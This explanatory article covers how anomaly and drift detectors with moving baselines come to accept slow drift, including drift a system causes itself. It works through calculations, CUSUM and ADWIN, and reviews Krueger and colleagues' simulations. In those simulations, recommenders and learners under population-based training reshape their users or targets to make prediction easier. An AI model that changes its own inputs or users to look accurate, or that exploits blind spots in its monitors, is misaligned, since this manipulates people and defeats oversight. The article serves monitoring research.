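# Why input anomaly detectors come to treat slow, self-caused distribution shift as normal

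## Input monitors, their baselines, and systems that change their own inputs

An input anomaly detector is a monitor that raises an alarm when the data entering a system look unlike its baseline, a stored description of normal data. Operators use such monitors on computer networks, production lines and machine-learning services, and many of these monitors update their baselines as conditions change. Updating keeps the monitor useful, but it also lets a slow enough change pass without an alarm. Some systems may partly cause that change themselves, because their actions alter the data they later receive.

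An ordinary smoke detector shows how a monitor can adjust to a slow change and stay silent. A simple detector compares its sensor's signal with a fixed threshold. Over the years, dust settles in the sensing chamber and components age, so the signal in clean air rises until the alarm sounds without a fire. Manufacturers therefore add drift compensation, which in its simplest form raises the alarm threshold to offset this rise. But thin smoke also raises the signal, so the compensation offsets some of the smoke's effect too.

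Department of Standards Malaysia's *Fire Detection and Fire Alarm Systems* (2005), identical in text to the European standard for these detectors, limits how much compensation may delay an alarm. Let A be the smoke density at which an uncompensated detector sounds. If smoke thickens at A/4 per hour, that detector sounds after 4 hours. A compensated detector is allowed up to 1.6 times as long, or about 6.4 hours, by which time the smoke density and the detector's threshold have both reached 1.6A. The standard sets no time limit for smoke that thickens more slowly than A/4 per hour, on the assumption that any fire serious enough to endanger life or property would develop at least that fast.

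Massingberd-Mundy and Vayeda, of the detector maker Xtralis, conclude that a fire that takes five hours to develop could remain undetected indefinitely. Their company sells a detector without drift compensation, and "indefinitely" is slightly overstated. Another clause in the standard limits the range of compensation, so a fire that kept growing should eventually exceed that range, though one that smouldered and levelled off might not. Massingberd-Mundy and Vayeda also point out that the standard has no rule about undoing compensation, so a single day of forest-fire haze could leave a detector insensitive long after the air has cleared. The issue is still current, as ISO (2023) includes an annex on drift compensation in its smoke-detector standard.

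### Single items and windows of data

A detector that judges one item at a time computes an anomaly score f(x) for each item x and compares it with a threshold. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of security monitors, describes two common designs. An autoencoder learns to compress normal data and rebuild them, and its score is the rebuilding error, which is small for familiar items and large for strange ones. A sequence model learns to predict the next entry in, say, a system log, and the monitor raises an alarm when the actual entry had a low predicted probability. Engineers train both kinds on normal data only. The detector can then catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but its reliability depends on how accurately it has learned what is normal.

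A drift detector works on batches. It tests whether the distribution of a data stream, or a model's error on it, has changed over time. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, a survey of methods that need no labels, break the procedure into four steps:

1. Collect data, usually in a reference window and a recent window.
2. Summarise each window, for instance as a histogram.
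3. Compute how far apart the summaries are.
4. Convert that distance to a common scale, often by a statistical test.

Suppose the stream consists of network connections. In the reference window, 60% are web traffic, 30% are mail and 10% are name lookups; in the recent window, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.1. Whether that is unusually large depends on how many connections each window holds, so the detector can pool the two windows, redraw pairs of samples from the pool many times, and count how often the distance is at least 0.1. If this rarely happens, the detector raises an alarm. A single-item detector might raise no alarm here, because the additional name lookups look like the earlier ones.

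In the statistical sense, a false alarm is an alarm when the distribution has not changed, and a miss is a change that raises no alarm. Hinder and colleagues argue that no practical detector can rule out misses, because smaller changes take more data to distinguish from noise. Designers therefore concentrate on limiting false alarms. This works badly for catching slow drift, which changes the distribution only slightly over any short period. Operators also use "false alarm" more loosely, for an alarm about a real but harmless change, and much of the pressure to update baselines comes from these alarms.

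A monitor can combine the two designs by averaging the anomaly score over a batch and checking for a rise. According to the survey, this works poorly as a general drift monitor because the data can change without changing the model's score.

### Four kinds of baseline

A **fixed** baseline keeps the same reference data until somebody resets it. It is anchored if the operator chose those data when the system was trustworthy and never updates them.

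A **growing** baseline keeps its starting point and adds each new observation. Recent data affect what counts as normal, but each addition has less influence as the data accumulate. After a thousand equally weighted days, one more day carries about a thousandth of the total weight.

A **sliding** baseline has a constant length and moves along the stream. A thirty-day window excludes all data older than thirty days, however good those data were. In many drift detectors, the reference and recent windows both slide, with the reference window trailing the recent one.

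An **exponentially weighted** baseline has no sharp edge. At each step the monitor mixes a little of the new observation into the old average:

b_t = (1 − α) b_{t−1} + α x_t

Here b_t is the baseline after step t, x_t is the new observation, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the baseline updates. An observation k steps old has the weight α(1 − α)^k. With α = 0.01, an observation loses half its weight in about 69 steps.

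Hinder and colleagues list the first three, and their fourth category is an implicit window, contained in a model fitted to the data. For example, an autoencoder trained on last year's traffic is a baseline whose weights encode that traffic. Retraining the detector therefore moves the baseline, even if the team doesn't think of it that way. A moving baseline takes in recent data through a sliding window, a weighted average or scheduled recalibration. Recalibration here means any refitting of the baseline or the alarm threshold to newer data, on a schedule or after a trigger. The amount of steady drift a moving baseline hides can be calculated simply from the speed of the drift and the speed of the updating.

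### Why operators let the baseline move

Never moving the threshold would avoid the smoke detector's problem, but it has drawbacks. *AnoShift*, a 2022 benchmark by Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, illustrates them with network traffic. The ​data come from 348 honeypots, machines that pose as ordinary computers to attract attackers, at Kyoto University between November 2006 and December 2015. The team trained eleven anomaly detectors on traffic from 2006 to 2010, then tested each one on held-out traffic from those same years, on traffic from 2011 to 2013, and on traffic from 2014 and 2015.

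The detectors were scored by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal connection. Random guessing scores 50 out of 100.

| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 86 | 75 | 27 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 92 | 79 | 35 |
| Autoencoder | 81 | 44 | 20 |
| BERT-style language model | 85 | 86 | 28 |

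Nine of the eleven did worse on the middle period than on the training years, and ten scored below 50 on the last period. A detector that scores 27 ranks most attacks as more normal than normal traffic. Dragoi and colleagues found that the late attacks resembled the normal traffic of the early years. They also point out that name-lookup (DNS) traffic rose from 4% of the total in 2013 to 37% in 2014. So a fairly sudden change caused the worst of the drop, on top of years of gradual decline. Honeypot traffic is also unusual in that attacks make up almost 90% of it, so the exact figures should not be applied to an office network.

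The study is strong evidence against leaving a detector alone for years, but weaker evidence that updating solves the problem. The team compared three ways of training the language model on successive years up to 2010: pooling all the years so far, fine-tuning on each new year, and distillation, in which a new model learns from the new year's data and from its predecessor's predictions. Distillation beat the other two by a little over 3% on average across the later years, a small gain compared with a fall of more than 50 points. However, training stopped in 2010 for all three versions, so the study did not test what happens when an operator keeps updating.

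Han and colleagues describe the same pressure from the operator's side. New patches, devices and protocols all change what normal looks like, and a detector that nobody updates then produces many false alarms and misses many anomalies. Operators can retrain on a schedule, but these errors continue if an update comes late, and labelling the data is a lot of work. Their system, OWAD, first tests for a shift, then picks out the few new samples that contribute most to it and has a person label those before the model learns from them. Without labels, the detector can fail to distinguish a harmless change in normal behaviour from a real anomaly. Labelling single samples may still not expose a slow shift, since each sample may be acceptable taken alone.

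Industry practice favours recent data. Microsoft's *Understanding and adapting to data drift*, an undated guidance page, says that drift detection usually relies on sliding windows, comparing the newest data with a historical window. It says the most typical industry approach to updating models is to replace them on a schedule with models trained on data from a set recent period. It accepts the assumption that recent data are the most relevant but criticises the fixed schedule, because with daily retraining, a change that arrives an hour after the last update can cause errors for 23 hours. Microsoft prefers to let a drift detector trigger the update.

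None of this is an official rule on which data should serve as the baseline. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST that drew on practitioner workshops and a literature review.

### Shift that a system causes itself

Microsoft defines drift as a legitimate change in the process that generates the data. Its example is a streaming viewer whose taste shifts over the years from teen dramas to documentaries. The recommender should adapt to this change, and a moving baseline suits that purpose. But the viewer spent those years choosing from what the recommender offered, so the recommendations may have caused some of the change in taste.

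*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for self-induced shift, a change in a system's input distribution caused by the system's own outputs or actions. Outside drift is change that would have happened without the system. The paper's example is a crash predictor that is trained on summer data and is then used on snowy roads.

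Outside drift is the change over time in Q_t, the distribution of inputs there would have been at time t had nobody deployed the system. Self-induced shift is the gap between Q_t and P_t, the distribution with the system running. A drift detector compares P at one date with P at another. It has no data from Q, so it cannot determine the cause of a shift from that comparison alone. Reference data from before deployment contain none of the system's influence, whereas a sliding window that began after deployment already contains some, and contains more with each update.

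Krueger and colleagues also distinguish changes in P(x) from changes in P(y|x), where x is a user of a news service and y is what that user clicks on. P(x) changes when the mix of users changes. Inflammatory articles, for example, may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. P(y|x) changes when a given user's interests change. Exposure to a false story tends to make people rate it as more accurate, and presumably raises their interest in it later. A monitor that receives only x can detect the first kind of change. If the same users keep coming and only their interests change, the distribution of x stays the same, so the monitor can't detect the change with any baseline.

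Monitoring the model's error instead of its inputs may not help, because the users who remain, or the users the system has changed, can be easier to predict. Accuracy then rises as the audience changes. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service in which certain training methods speed up this change.

Self-induced shift is not always a fault. A system that warns drivers of an imminent collision changes its own data when it works, because the drivers brake and the predicted collisions do not happen. A monitor that raised an alarm at every self-induced shift would therefore raise one when the system succeeded. Krueger and colleagues distinguish acceptable from unacceptable shift by the system's purpose. Designers want fewer collisions, but they do not want an audience that has been changed to suit the predictor. Comparing two input windows does not provide the information about goals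 needed to make that judgement.

Even a correct alarm about a harmful shift has to arrive in time to prevent the harm. The detection delay is the time between the start of a change and the alarm. The last recoverable state is the last state from which an available response, such as retraining the model or switching it off, still prevents the harm. The smoke-detector standard allows a delay of 6.4 hours, and no alarm at all below a certain rate, because its drafters assumed that dangerous fires grow quickly. We cannot assume that harm grows quickly in a system that changes its own inputs a little with every action. For each of the following cases, the question is whether the alarm comes before the system passes its last recoverable state.

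## A worked example: steady slow drift and a baseline that moves with it

The simplest case is a single number that rises slightly with every item while an exponentially weighted baseline follows it. A recommender that changes its audience and a sensor that ages would give the same figures if they moved the input at the same speed, because the calculation doesn't depend on the cause of the rise. The figures in this example are original calculations, not published results.

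Suppose the mean of the input starts at 0 and rises by v per item, so that it equals vt at item t. Each input is this mean plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026), a survey of drift detectors, calls this kind of change incremental drift, in which the old distribution turns into the new one through intermediate stages and the difference between consecutive stages may not be statistically significant. The monitor compares each new input with the current baseline, then moves the baseline a fraction α of the way towards that input.

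### How far the baseline lags

Leave the noise aside for a moment, and let g_t be the gap between the mean of the input and the baseline at item t. Between one item and the next, the update closes a fraction α of the gap and the drift adds v:

g_{t+1} = (1 − α) g_t + v

The gap stops changing when the update removes exactly as much as the drift adds, which means αg = v. It therefore settles at

g = v/α

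With v = 0.002 and α = 0.01, the gap reaches 0.19 after about 300 items and settles at 0.2. Suppose the system becomes dangerous when the mean reaches 10, which happens at item 5,000. By then the baseline is at 9.8. The mean has moved ten standard deviations from where it started, but it is only 0.2 above what the monitor treats as normal.

The average of the last w items trails the mean by v(w + 1)/2, so a sliding window of 199 items has the same lag of 0.2. A growing baseline trails by vt/2, which keeps increasing and reaches 3 at item 3,000. A detector with an exponentially weighted baseline can also catch the drift if the baseline moves slowly enough relative to it. With α = 0.0001, the gap would pass 3 near item 1,625, because the baseline would barely have moved by then.

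### Thirteen alarms instead of seven

With the noise added back, the monitor raises an alarm when an input exceeds the baseline by more than 3. Without drift, each item has about a 0.14% chance of causing an alarm, which gives about 7 alarms in 5,000 items. The drift raises that chance to about 0.26%, which gives about 13 alarms.

An operator who knew exactly how many alarms to expect could find 13 suspicious, since a stable stream would produce that many in only about one in 40 runs of this length. But the alarm rate levels off after a few hundred items, so alarms are no more frequent near item 4,900 than near item 500. Each comes from a single unusual input with ordinary ones on either side. An operator who found the alarms a nuisance could bring their rate back to what it would be without drift by raising the threshold from 3 to 3.2.

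The moving baseline also causes trouble if somebody fixes the drift. If a repair at item 5,000 returned the mean to 0 at once, the inputs would be about 9.8 below the baseline. A two-sided alarm would sound on most of the next hundred or so items, even though the system was back in its original condition.

The average gap would exceed 3 only if v were greater than 3α, or 0.03 per item, which is fifteen times the speed in the example.

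### The same stream against an anchored baseline

Suppose instead that the operator fixes the baseline at 0, the mean when the system was trustworthy. The mean passes the alarm threshold of 3 at item 1,500, which leaves 3,500 items before the danger point. Alarms become more frequent well before item 1,500. The first 500 items produce about 4, and the first 1,000 produce about 40, compared with 1 or 2 in a stable stream.

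A monitor can do much better by adding up small deviations instead of judging each item separately. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, trace to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. With the baseline at 0, the monitor computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is the amount by which an input may exceed the baseline without adding to the sum. Inputs below k reduce the sum, but never to less than zero.

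Take k = 0.25 and h = 8, and follow the average path, again without noise. For the first 125 items the mean is no higher than 0.25, so the sum stays at zero. After that, successive items add v, 2v, 3v and so on, and n items add about vn²/2. This reaches h when n is √(2h/v), or about 89 items. The alarm therefore comes at item 214, when the mean has moved by

k + √(2hv) = 0.25 + √0.032 ≈ 0.43

That is about 4% of the way to the danger point. With noise, the alarm can come well before or after item 214, and it would come earlier in more than half of noisy streams.

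The comparison is fair because both monitors have about the same false alarm rate on a stable stream. By a standard approximation, the CUSUM with these settings raises a false alarm about once in 740 items, as does a single-item alarm at 3 with a fixed baseline.

| Drift per item | Item at which the mean reaches 10 | Gap to the moving baseline | Item at which CUSUM raises an alarm | Displacement at that alarm |
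|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 2.0 | 41 | 0.82 |
| 0.002 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 214 | 0.43 |
| 0.0002 | 50,000 | 0.02 | 1,533 | 0.31 |

The anchored CUSUM needs more items to detect slower drift, but it detects it at a smaller displacement because the sum has more time to build up. With the moving baseline, slower drift leaves a smaller gap. The miss therefore happens because the baseline moves, not because of slowness alone. Feeding the CUSUM differences from the moving baseline confirms this. The average difference is 0.2, below the allowance of 0.25, so on the average path the sum stays at zero, although noise would still set it off more often than in a stable stream.

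In the last row of the table, false alarms occur once every 740 items, so an operator would expect about two before item 1,533 and would have little reason to take the alarm at that point seriously. Raising the threshold to h = 20 fixes this. False alarms fall to about one in 300,000 items, and the drift of 0.0002 is still detected at a displacement of 0.34 instead of 0.31. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, but the displacement at detection grows only with the square root of h.

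### Harmless wandering

Anchoring is easier in this example than in practice because the mean only drifts towards danger. Real inputs also shift for harmless reasons, such as seasons, new devices or a change of customers. If the mean rose harmlessly to 1 and stayed there, each item would add 0.75 to the sum on average, and the CUSUM would raise an alarm within 11 items. An operator can prevent this only by raising k above the level that harmless shifts reach.

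Call that level W, and set k to W + 0.25 to keep the earlier margin. The CUSUM then detects the drift at a displacement of about W + 0.43:

- If W is 1, the alarm comes at item 714, still very early.
- If W is 9, it comes at item 4,714, which leaves 286 items to respond.
- If W is 10, it comes after the danger point.

Anchoring therefore helps only if harmless wandering is smaller than the distance to danger, by enough to leave time for a response. No choice of k and h removes this limit, because a monitor that must not raise an alarm for any displacement up to W cannot raise one for a smaller displacement.

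Ram and Ramdas prove a general version of this limit for a single abrupt change. They treat a whole class of distributions as normal, such as every distribution with a mean of at most m, and give sensor drift as a reason for using such a broad class. The average time to a false alarm must be at least γ for every distribution in the class. As γ grows, no detector can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than log γ divided by I, where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the changed distribution from the nearest normal one. For Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 1, I is (μ − m)²/2, where μ is the mean after the change. Moving the edge of "normal" halfway towards μ therefore makes the minimum delay four times as long.

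Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, asks when detection is possible under a strict limit on false alarms. Detection requires that, for each harmful distribution, some event in a finite block of observations is more probable under that distribution than under any normal one. A countable list of such events must also cover all the harmful distributions. If the operator's definition of normal already includes the harmful distribution, no such event exists. Both results assume independent data and a single change from one stable state to another, so neither gives a delay for steady drift. But the same obstacle applies to drift, because a monitor cannot distinguish harmful inputs from normal ones if its definition of normal includes both.

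Some harmless changes never reverse. For example, a monitor with a baseline set before the jump in name lookups in Dragoi and colleagues' honeypot traffic would keep raising alarms until somebody reset it. Resetting is reasonable, but repeated resets turn an anchored baseline back into a moving one. In the worked example, suppose the operator investigates each CUSUM alarm, finds nothing wrong with a shift of 0.43, and makes the current mean the new baseline. The next alarm comes 214 items later, after another shift of 0.43. The operator would approve 23 of these shifts before item 5,000. Keeping the first baseline alongside the newest one would show the total shift the operator had approved.

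### What two sliding windows can miss

The monitor in this example compares single items with an average. A drift detector that compares two batches can do better. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) establishes exactly what such a detector can miss when it has unlimited data.

The theorem concerns an idealised detector that has access to the true distribution at every moment, so there is no sampling error. It raises an alarm if the distributions in its two windows differ at all. Let f(t) be the probability at time t of some event, such as a network connection being a name lookup. The detector raises no alarm only if, for every such event, the average of f over the first window always equals its average over the second.

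Consider two adjacent windows of length l that slide along the stream together. The proof for this case can be put briefly:

1. The average of f over a window must equal its average over the next window, wherever the windows start. The windowed average therefore repeats with period l.
2. The rate at which the windowed average changes is proportional to f(t + l) − f(t), so this difference also repeats with period l.
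3. If the difference were not zero, f would change by the same amount in every period and would eventually go above 1 or below 0. A probability cannot do that, so f(t + l) = f(t).

Therefore, only periodic drift whose cycle fits the window exactly escapes detection. For example, two one-week windows always contain the same mix of weekdays and weekends. The third step no longer holds on a stream of finite length, so a few other patterns can escape too, such as a periodic swing that grows over time. A steady rise does not escape, because the later window always has the higher average.

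A fixed reference window misses drift only if the later data repeat in a cycle as long as the sliding window and have the same average as the reference. A growing reference window misses only drift that ended before the first comparison. Which drift is missed depends on the windows, not on the distance measure, as long as that measure is zero only for identical distributions.

Hinder and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 items with a sliding window of 100, using a permutation test like the one described earlier for network traffic. They ran each set-up 500 times and recorded the smallest p-value from each run. For periodic drift that fitted the window, two sliding windows mostly gave smallest p-values between 0.27 and 0.39, far too high to raise an alarm, while the growing reference window gave values near zero. The predictions held in all but one of the combinations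 they tried.

The theorem is compatible with the worked example, where slow one-way drift goes unnoticed because the windows contain too little data. The true means of two adjacent windows of 100 readings differ by 100v, or 0.2. With a noise level of 1, the difference between the two windows' averages has a standard error of about 0.14. The drift is therefore only 1.4 standard errors, which is too little for a cautious test. If each window contained 10,000 readings from the same stretch of time, the same difference would be 14 standard errors.

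Longer windows also help, because they increase the difference between the means and reduce the noise. With 200 items in each window, the means differ by 0.4, or 4 standard errors. A moving reference can therefore detect this drift, but for any window length, a slow enough drift stays below the threshold indefinitely. With 200-item windows and an alarm at 3 standard errors, any drift slower than 0.0015 per item does so.

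Operators create a second gap when they set a tolerant threshold. The idealised detector reacts to any difference. In practice, an operator with plenty of data may decide to ignore differences below, say, 0.5, because small differences are usually harmless. More data then doesn't help, because two windows of 100 items will still differ by only 0.2 when the mean is at 10.

Hinder and colleagues also used the periodic blind spot to help find a leak in a water network. They applied a detector with two sliding windows to the network's pressure readings. Water demand follows daily and weekly cycles. With one-day windows the detector picked out weekends, but with one-week windows it mainly picked out the leak. A suitable window therefore partly solves the problem of harmless wandering. It removes a cycle of known length, but not harmless change that has no regular cycle.

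Running several detectors together leaves less drift undetected, because drift goes unnoticed only if every detector misses it. In the worked example, a sliding comparison for sudden changes and an anchored comparison for accumulated ones would make a useful pair.

### ADWIN and its guarantee for gradual change

The right window length depends on the speed of the drift, which the operator does not know beforehand. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which sets the length from the data. ADWIN has become a common standard for comparison.

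ADWIN keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1. When a value arrives, the algorithm adds it to the window and checks every way of cutting the window into an older part with n₁ values and a newer part with n₂. It then compares the difference between the two averages with a threshold. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, use a slightly modified form of the original threshold:

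ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n₁) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n₂)

A smaller δ makes false alarms rarer. If the difference is at least ε for some cut, ADWIN reports a change and discards the older part. Otherwise it keeps everything, and the window continues to grow.

Bifet and Gavaldà bounded ADWIN's rates of false alarms and misses. Komiyama and colleagues point out that the original proof is incomplete because it treats the window's length as fixed, when it depends on the data. They instead bound ADWIN's error, the distance between the window's average and the true current mean. If the mean of a stream of T items changes by at most T^(−d) per item, with d between 0 and 3/2, the total expected error grows no faster than about T^(1−d/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The expected error per item therefore approaches zero as the stream gets longer and the drift slower.

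The exponent comes from a rough comparison of drift and noise. Across a window of n items, the mean moves by about bn, while the noise in an average of n items is about 1/√n. The drift is detectable only when bn is larger than 1/√n, so the window grows until n is about b^(−2/3). At that length, the mean moves by about b^(1/3) across the window. If the drift is a thousand times slower, the window becomes a hundred times longer and the error ten times smaller.

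The theorem guarantees that the baseline stays close to the current mean, however far that mean has moved. This is useful in a learning system, which needs an accurate estimate of current conditions, but it is a drawback in a safety monitor.

ADWIN does raise alarms during a slow drift. In this example, a mean rises steadily from 0.1 to a danger point of 0.9 over 5,000 items, and δ = 1/T³, the setting that Komiyama and colleagues use for abrupt change. This is again an original calculation on the average path. The most sensitive cut is in the middle of the window, and the two halves first differ enough to trigger an alarm when the window contains about 2,520 items. By then the mean has reached 0.5, halfway to the danger point. ADWIN reports a difference of about 0.2 between the halves and discards the older one. A second alarm follows near item 3,780 and also reports a difference of about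 0.2, although the mean is now 0.6 above its starting value. A third would come just after the danger point. Ordinary settings are less strict and give earlier alarms, but each alarm still measures only the change within the current window. An operator who wants to know the total change has to store the starting value separately.

### The Window Dilemma

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) go further and argue that drift detection as usually practised is an ill-posed problem. In their illustration, which resembles the worked example, the mean of a Gaussian input with a standard deviation of 1 climbs in small steps from 0 to 10 over 100 units of time. If a detector cuts this record in the middle and compares the halves, the two averages differ by only about 5. Moving the cut towards one end describes the distribution at that end well but the distribution at the other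 end poorly. The size of the measured drift therefore depends on where the detector cuts, and nobody can choose the best cut without already knowing how the data changed.

Real streams rarely come with a record of when the distribution changed, so researchers often judge a detector by whether a model becomes more accurate when it is retrained after the detector's alarms. Gower-Winter and colleagues' second argument is that this is a fallacy, because detectors that raise more alarms cause more retraining, and retraining on recent data tends to help whether or not the alarms were correct.

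They tested how useful detectors are in practice on 11 real or partly real data streams, including electricity prices, insect sensors and weather records. They compared 22 methods, including two simple classifiers paired with ADWIN and three other detectors, as well as more advanced methods. ADWIN barely improved either simple classifier. With a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, its median rank was 12, compared with 13 for the tree alone. With naive Bayes, it ranked 16th, compared with 17th without a detector and 12th with resets on a fixed schedule.

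The best methods combined many decision trees. Gower-Winter and colleagues compared four of these, updating them all at the same intervals. Two were streaming methods, one of which uses drift detectors. The other two were ordinary random forests, one retrained on recent data only and the other on all the data so far. A retrained forest had the highest accuracy on all 11 streams, and on eight of them it was the one that used all the data. A forest that they never updated did badly on several streams, with 19% accuracy on slowly changing insect data, compared with 58% for the best forest.

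This is good evidence that a classifier often doesn't need a drift detector to stay accurate. It is weaker evidence about monitoring for danger, because a model can stay accurate by keeping up with the data. In the worked example, a model retrained every fifty items could predict well through item 5,000. The argument about where to cut is also weaker against an anchored baseline. An anchored monitor measures how far the current data are from the trusted reference, so the exact moment of change matters less.

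Alarms have to be checked whichever baseline is used. In the worked example, the alarm at item 214 is correct because the example specifies the drift. On a real stream, an operator with the same alarm would have to find out whether the change was real, what caused it and whether it was harmful. Gower-Winter and colleagues want detectors to report where and how the data changed as well as when.

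## A news recommender that changes its own audience

The worked example assumed the drift, but in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, the recommender causes it. Their experiment tests whether a different training method makes the drift worse.

The service has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty g, which determines how often it visits, and a list of interests W, with one number for each type of article. The loyalties start out almost equal, so each type makes up about a tenth of the early visits. A single step runs as follows:

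1. The simulation draws a visitor's type x at random, with a probability proportional to e^g.
2. The recommender, a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, receives the type and gives each kind of article a probability. It draws one kind from these probabilities and puts it at the top of the page.
3. The visitor clicks on an article, which the simulation draws according to that type's interests.
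4. The type's loyalty changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
5. The type's interest in the top article rises by 0.003, and the simulation rescales its ten interests so that their squares still add up to 1.
6. The network adjusts its weights to predict such clicks better.

Step 4 changes P(x), the mix of users, and step 5 changes P(y|x), what a given user clicks on. Small leads tend to grow. If a user type's interest in the top article is 1, a single visit raises its odds of visiting relative to any other type by about 3%. A type that visits more often gets more of these increases, and the network also gets more training in predicting its clicks.

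Krueger and colleagues' simulation tests what increases this shift when a recommender can cause it. They built the shift into the environment, so the simulation is not evidence that real recommenders change their users.

### The effect of population-based training

The researchers trained 20 recommenders side by side, each with its own copy of the audience. They ran 20 trials with population-based training and matched them with trials without it. Population-based training adds an outer loop, which here ranked the recommenders by accuracy every 10 steps and replaced the bottom four networks with copies of the top four.

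Ordinary training adjusts a network to predict the current click, regardless of who will visit later. The outer loop compares networks after their recommendations have had time to affect the audience. A network scores higher, and is more likely to spread, if its users have become easier to predict.

With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

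Faster learning could explain some of this without any selection for shift, because an accurate recommender shows people the same topic more often. So Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy, and with more shift above it. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the audience's changes. The comparison supports this but doesn't prove it, because accuracy depends partly on how far the audience has already shifted. The general pattern also held for other rates of change, as long as the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

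The 60% figure may not apply in other settings. Under the printed click formula, no kind of article could attract more than about 24% of a user type's clicks, so no recommender could reach 60% accuracy. The code presumably gave users stronger preferences than the formula does.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present when that behaviour would improve performance, and hidden when the learner acts as if the incentive were absent. In the news service, the incentive to change the audience is always present. Ordinary training hides it, and population-based training can reveal it even with the same performance measure.

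They isolated this effect in small "unit tests", in which a learner can improve its score either by doing the task or by changing the task. In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both have a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. One number, which can be called the lever, always has a variance of 1. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the lever, the other number will be exactly 0 at the next step, and therefore easy to predict. Otherwise it varies randomly. (The paper's introduction makes the first target the lever, while its section 7.1 makes it the second, but the mechanism is the same.)

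Predicting 0 for the lever gives an average squared error of 1, and predicting just above 0.5 gives about 1.25. If the other number also normally has a variance of 1, the learner can accept an extra error of 0.25 now to avoid an error of 1 at the next step.

Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it reduces only the current error, which moves the lever prediction towards 0. Learners trained with population-based training often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals between rankings. A large population is more likely to contain a learner whose lever prediction has risen above 0.5, and the outer loop then copies that learner.

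A second test used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so cooperating lost it half a point immediately but gained it a full point at the next step. The researchers set the agent to value only the immediate reward, which should have made it defect. Population-based training often produced cooperation instead. So did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop. The agent usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated it was often also collecting the reward for having cooperated before, and it wrongly credited that reward to its current move. Q-learning cooperated only from a specially chosen starting point, but the result shows that a learner set to ignore future rewards can still act in ways that increase them.

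### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They train several learners in parallel copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that makes its environment easier therefore passes the benefit to the next learner, so the outer loop is less likely to favour it. In the unit tests, this mostly reduced the unwanted behaviour to about the level of ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very short intervals, where agents in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

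In the news service, swapping had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the shift under population-based training. The copies of the audience start out identical but drift apart, so the best recommendations for one copy may be wrong for another.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reports that, in a version of the same simulation run with 100 random seeds, users ended up further from their original interests with swapping than without it. Swapping slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift in users' interests. But practice on varied audiences eventually made the networks more accurate, and more accurate networks caused more drift. Each learner also returns to the same copy after a full rotation, which leaves it some incentive to change that copy.

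### What a monitor would have recorded

Krueger and colleagues ran no monitors on the news service, but we can infer from their results that a monitor tracking the recommender's error would have recorded an improvement. A monitor that scored visitors one at a time would probably have raised no alarm either, even with an anchored baseline, because the type of visitor that came to dominate already made up a tenth of the audience at the start.

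A drift detector that compared batches of visitors could have caught the collapse while it was happening. Suppose the winning type's share rises steadily from 10% to 100% over 300 steps. Two adjacent windows of 50 visitors then differ by 15 percentage points, or about 1.5 standard errors near the middle of the rise. Two adjacent windows of 100 visitors differ by 30 points, or more than 4 standard errors.

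After the collapse, both windows contain the same single type of visitor, so a detector with a moving baseline finds no change, whatever the window length. If the operator recalibrated a single-item detector at this point, it would flag a returning visitor of one of the lost types as an anomaly.

Comparing current users with the initial users gives a different answer, and Krueger and colleagues measured the shift this way. They computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current and initial distributions of user types. If ten equally common types collapse to one, the divergence reaches ln 10, or about 2.3, and stays there for as long as the collapse lasts. To track changes in interests, they used the cosine distance between each type's current and initial interests. An operator who logs user types could make the first comparison. The second is harder outside a simulation, because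 a real service records clicks, which depend on what it showed as well as on what people like.

An anchored alarm would also have to go off early. Only types that visit can gain loyalty, so once a type has almost disappeared, better recommendations rarely reach it. The last recoverable state therefore comes before the collapse is complete, while the falling error still looks like an improvement.

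### Which preferences to score

Recommenders that plan ahead have a more direct incentive to change users than the short-sighted learners in the news service. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that the recommendations make convenient. It scored the same recommendations by users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

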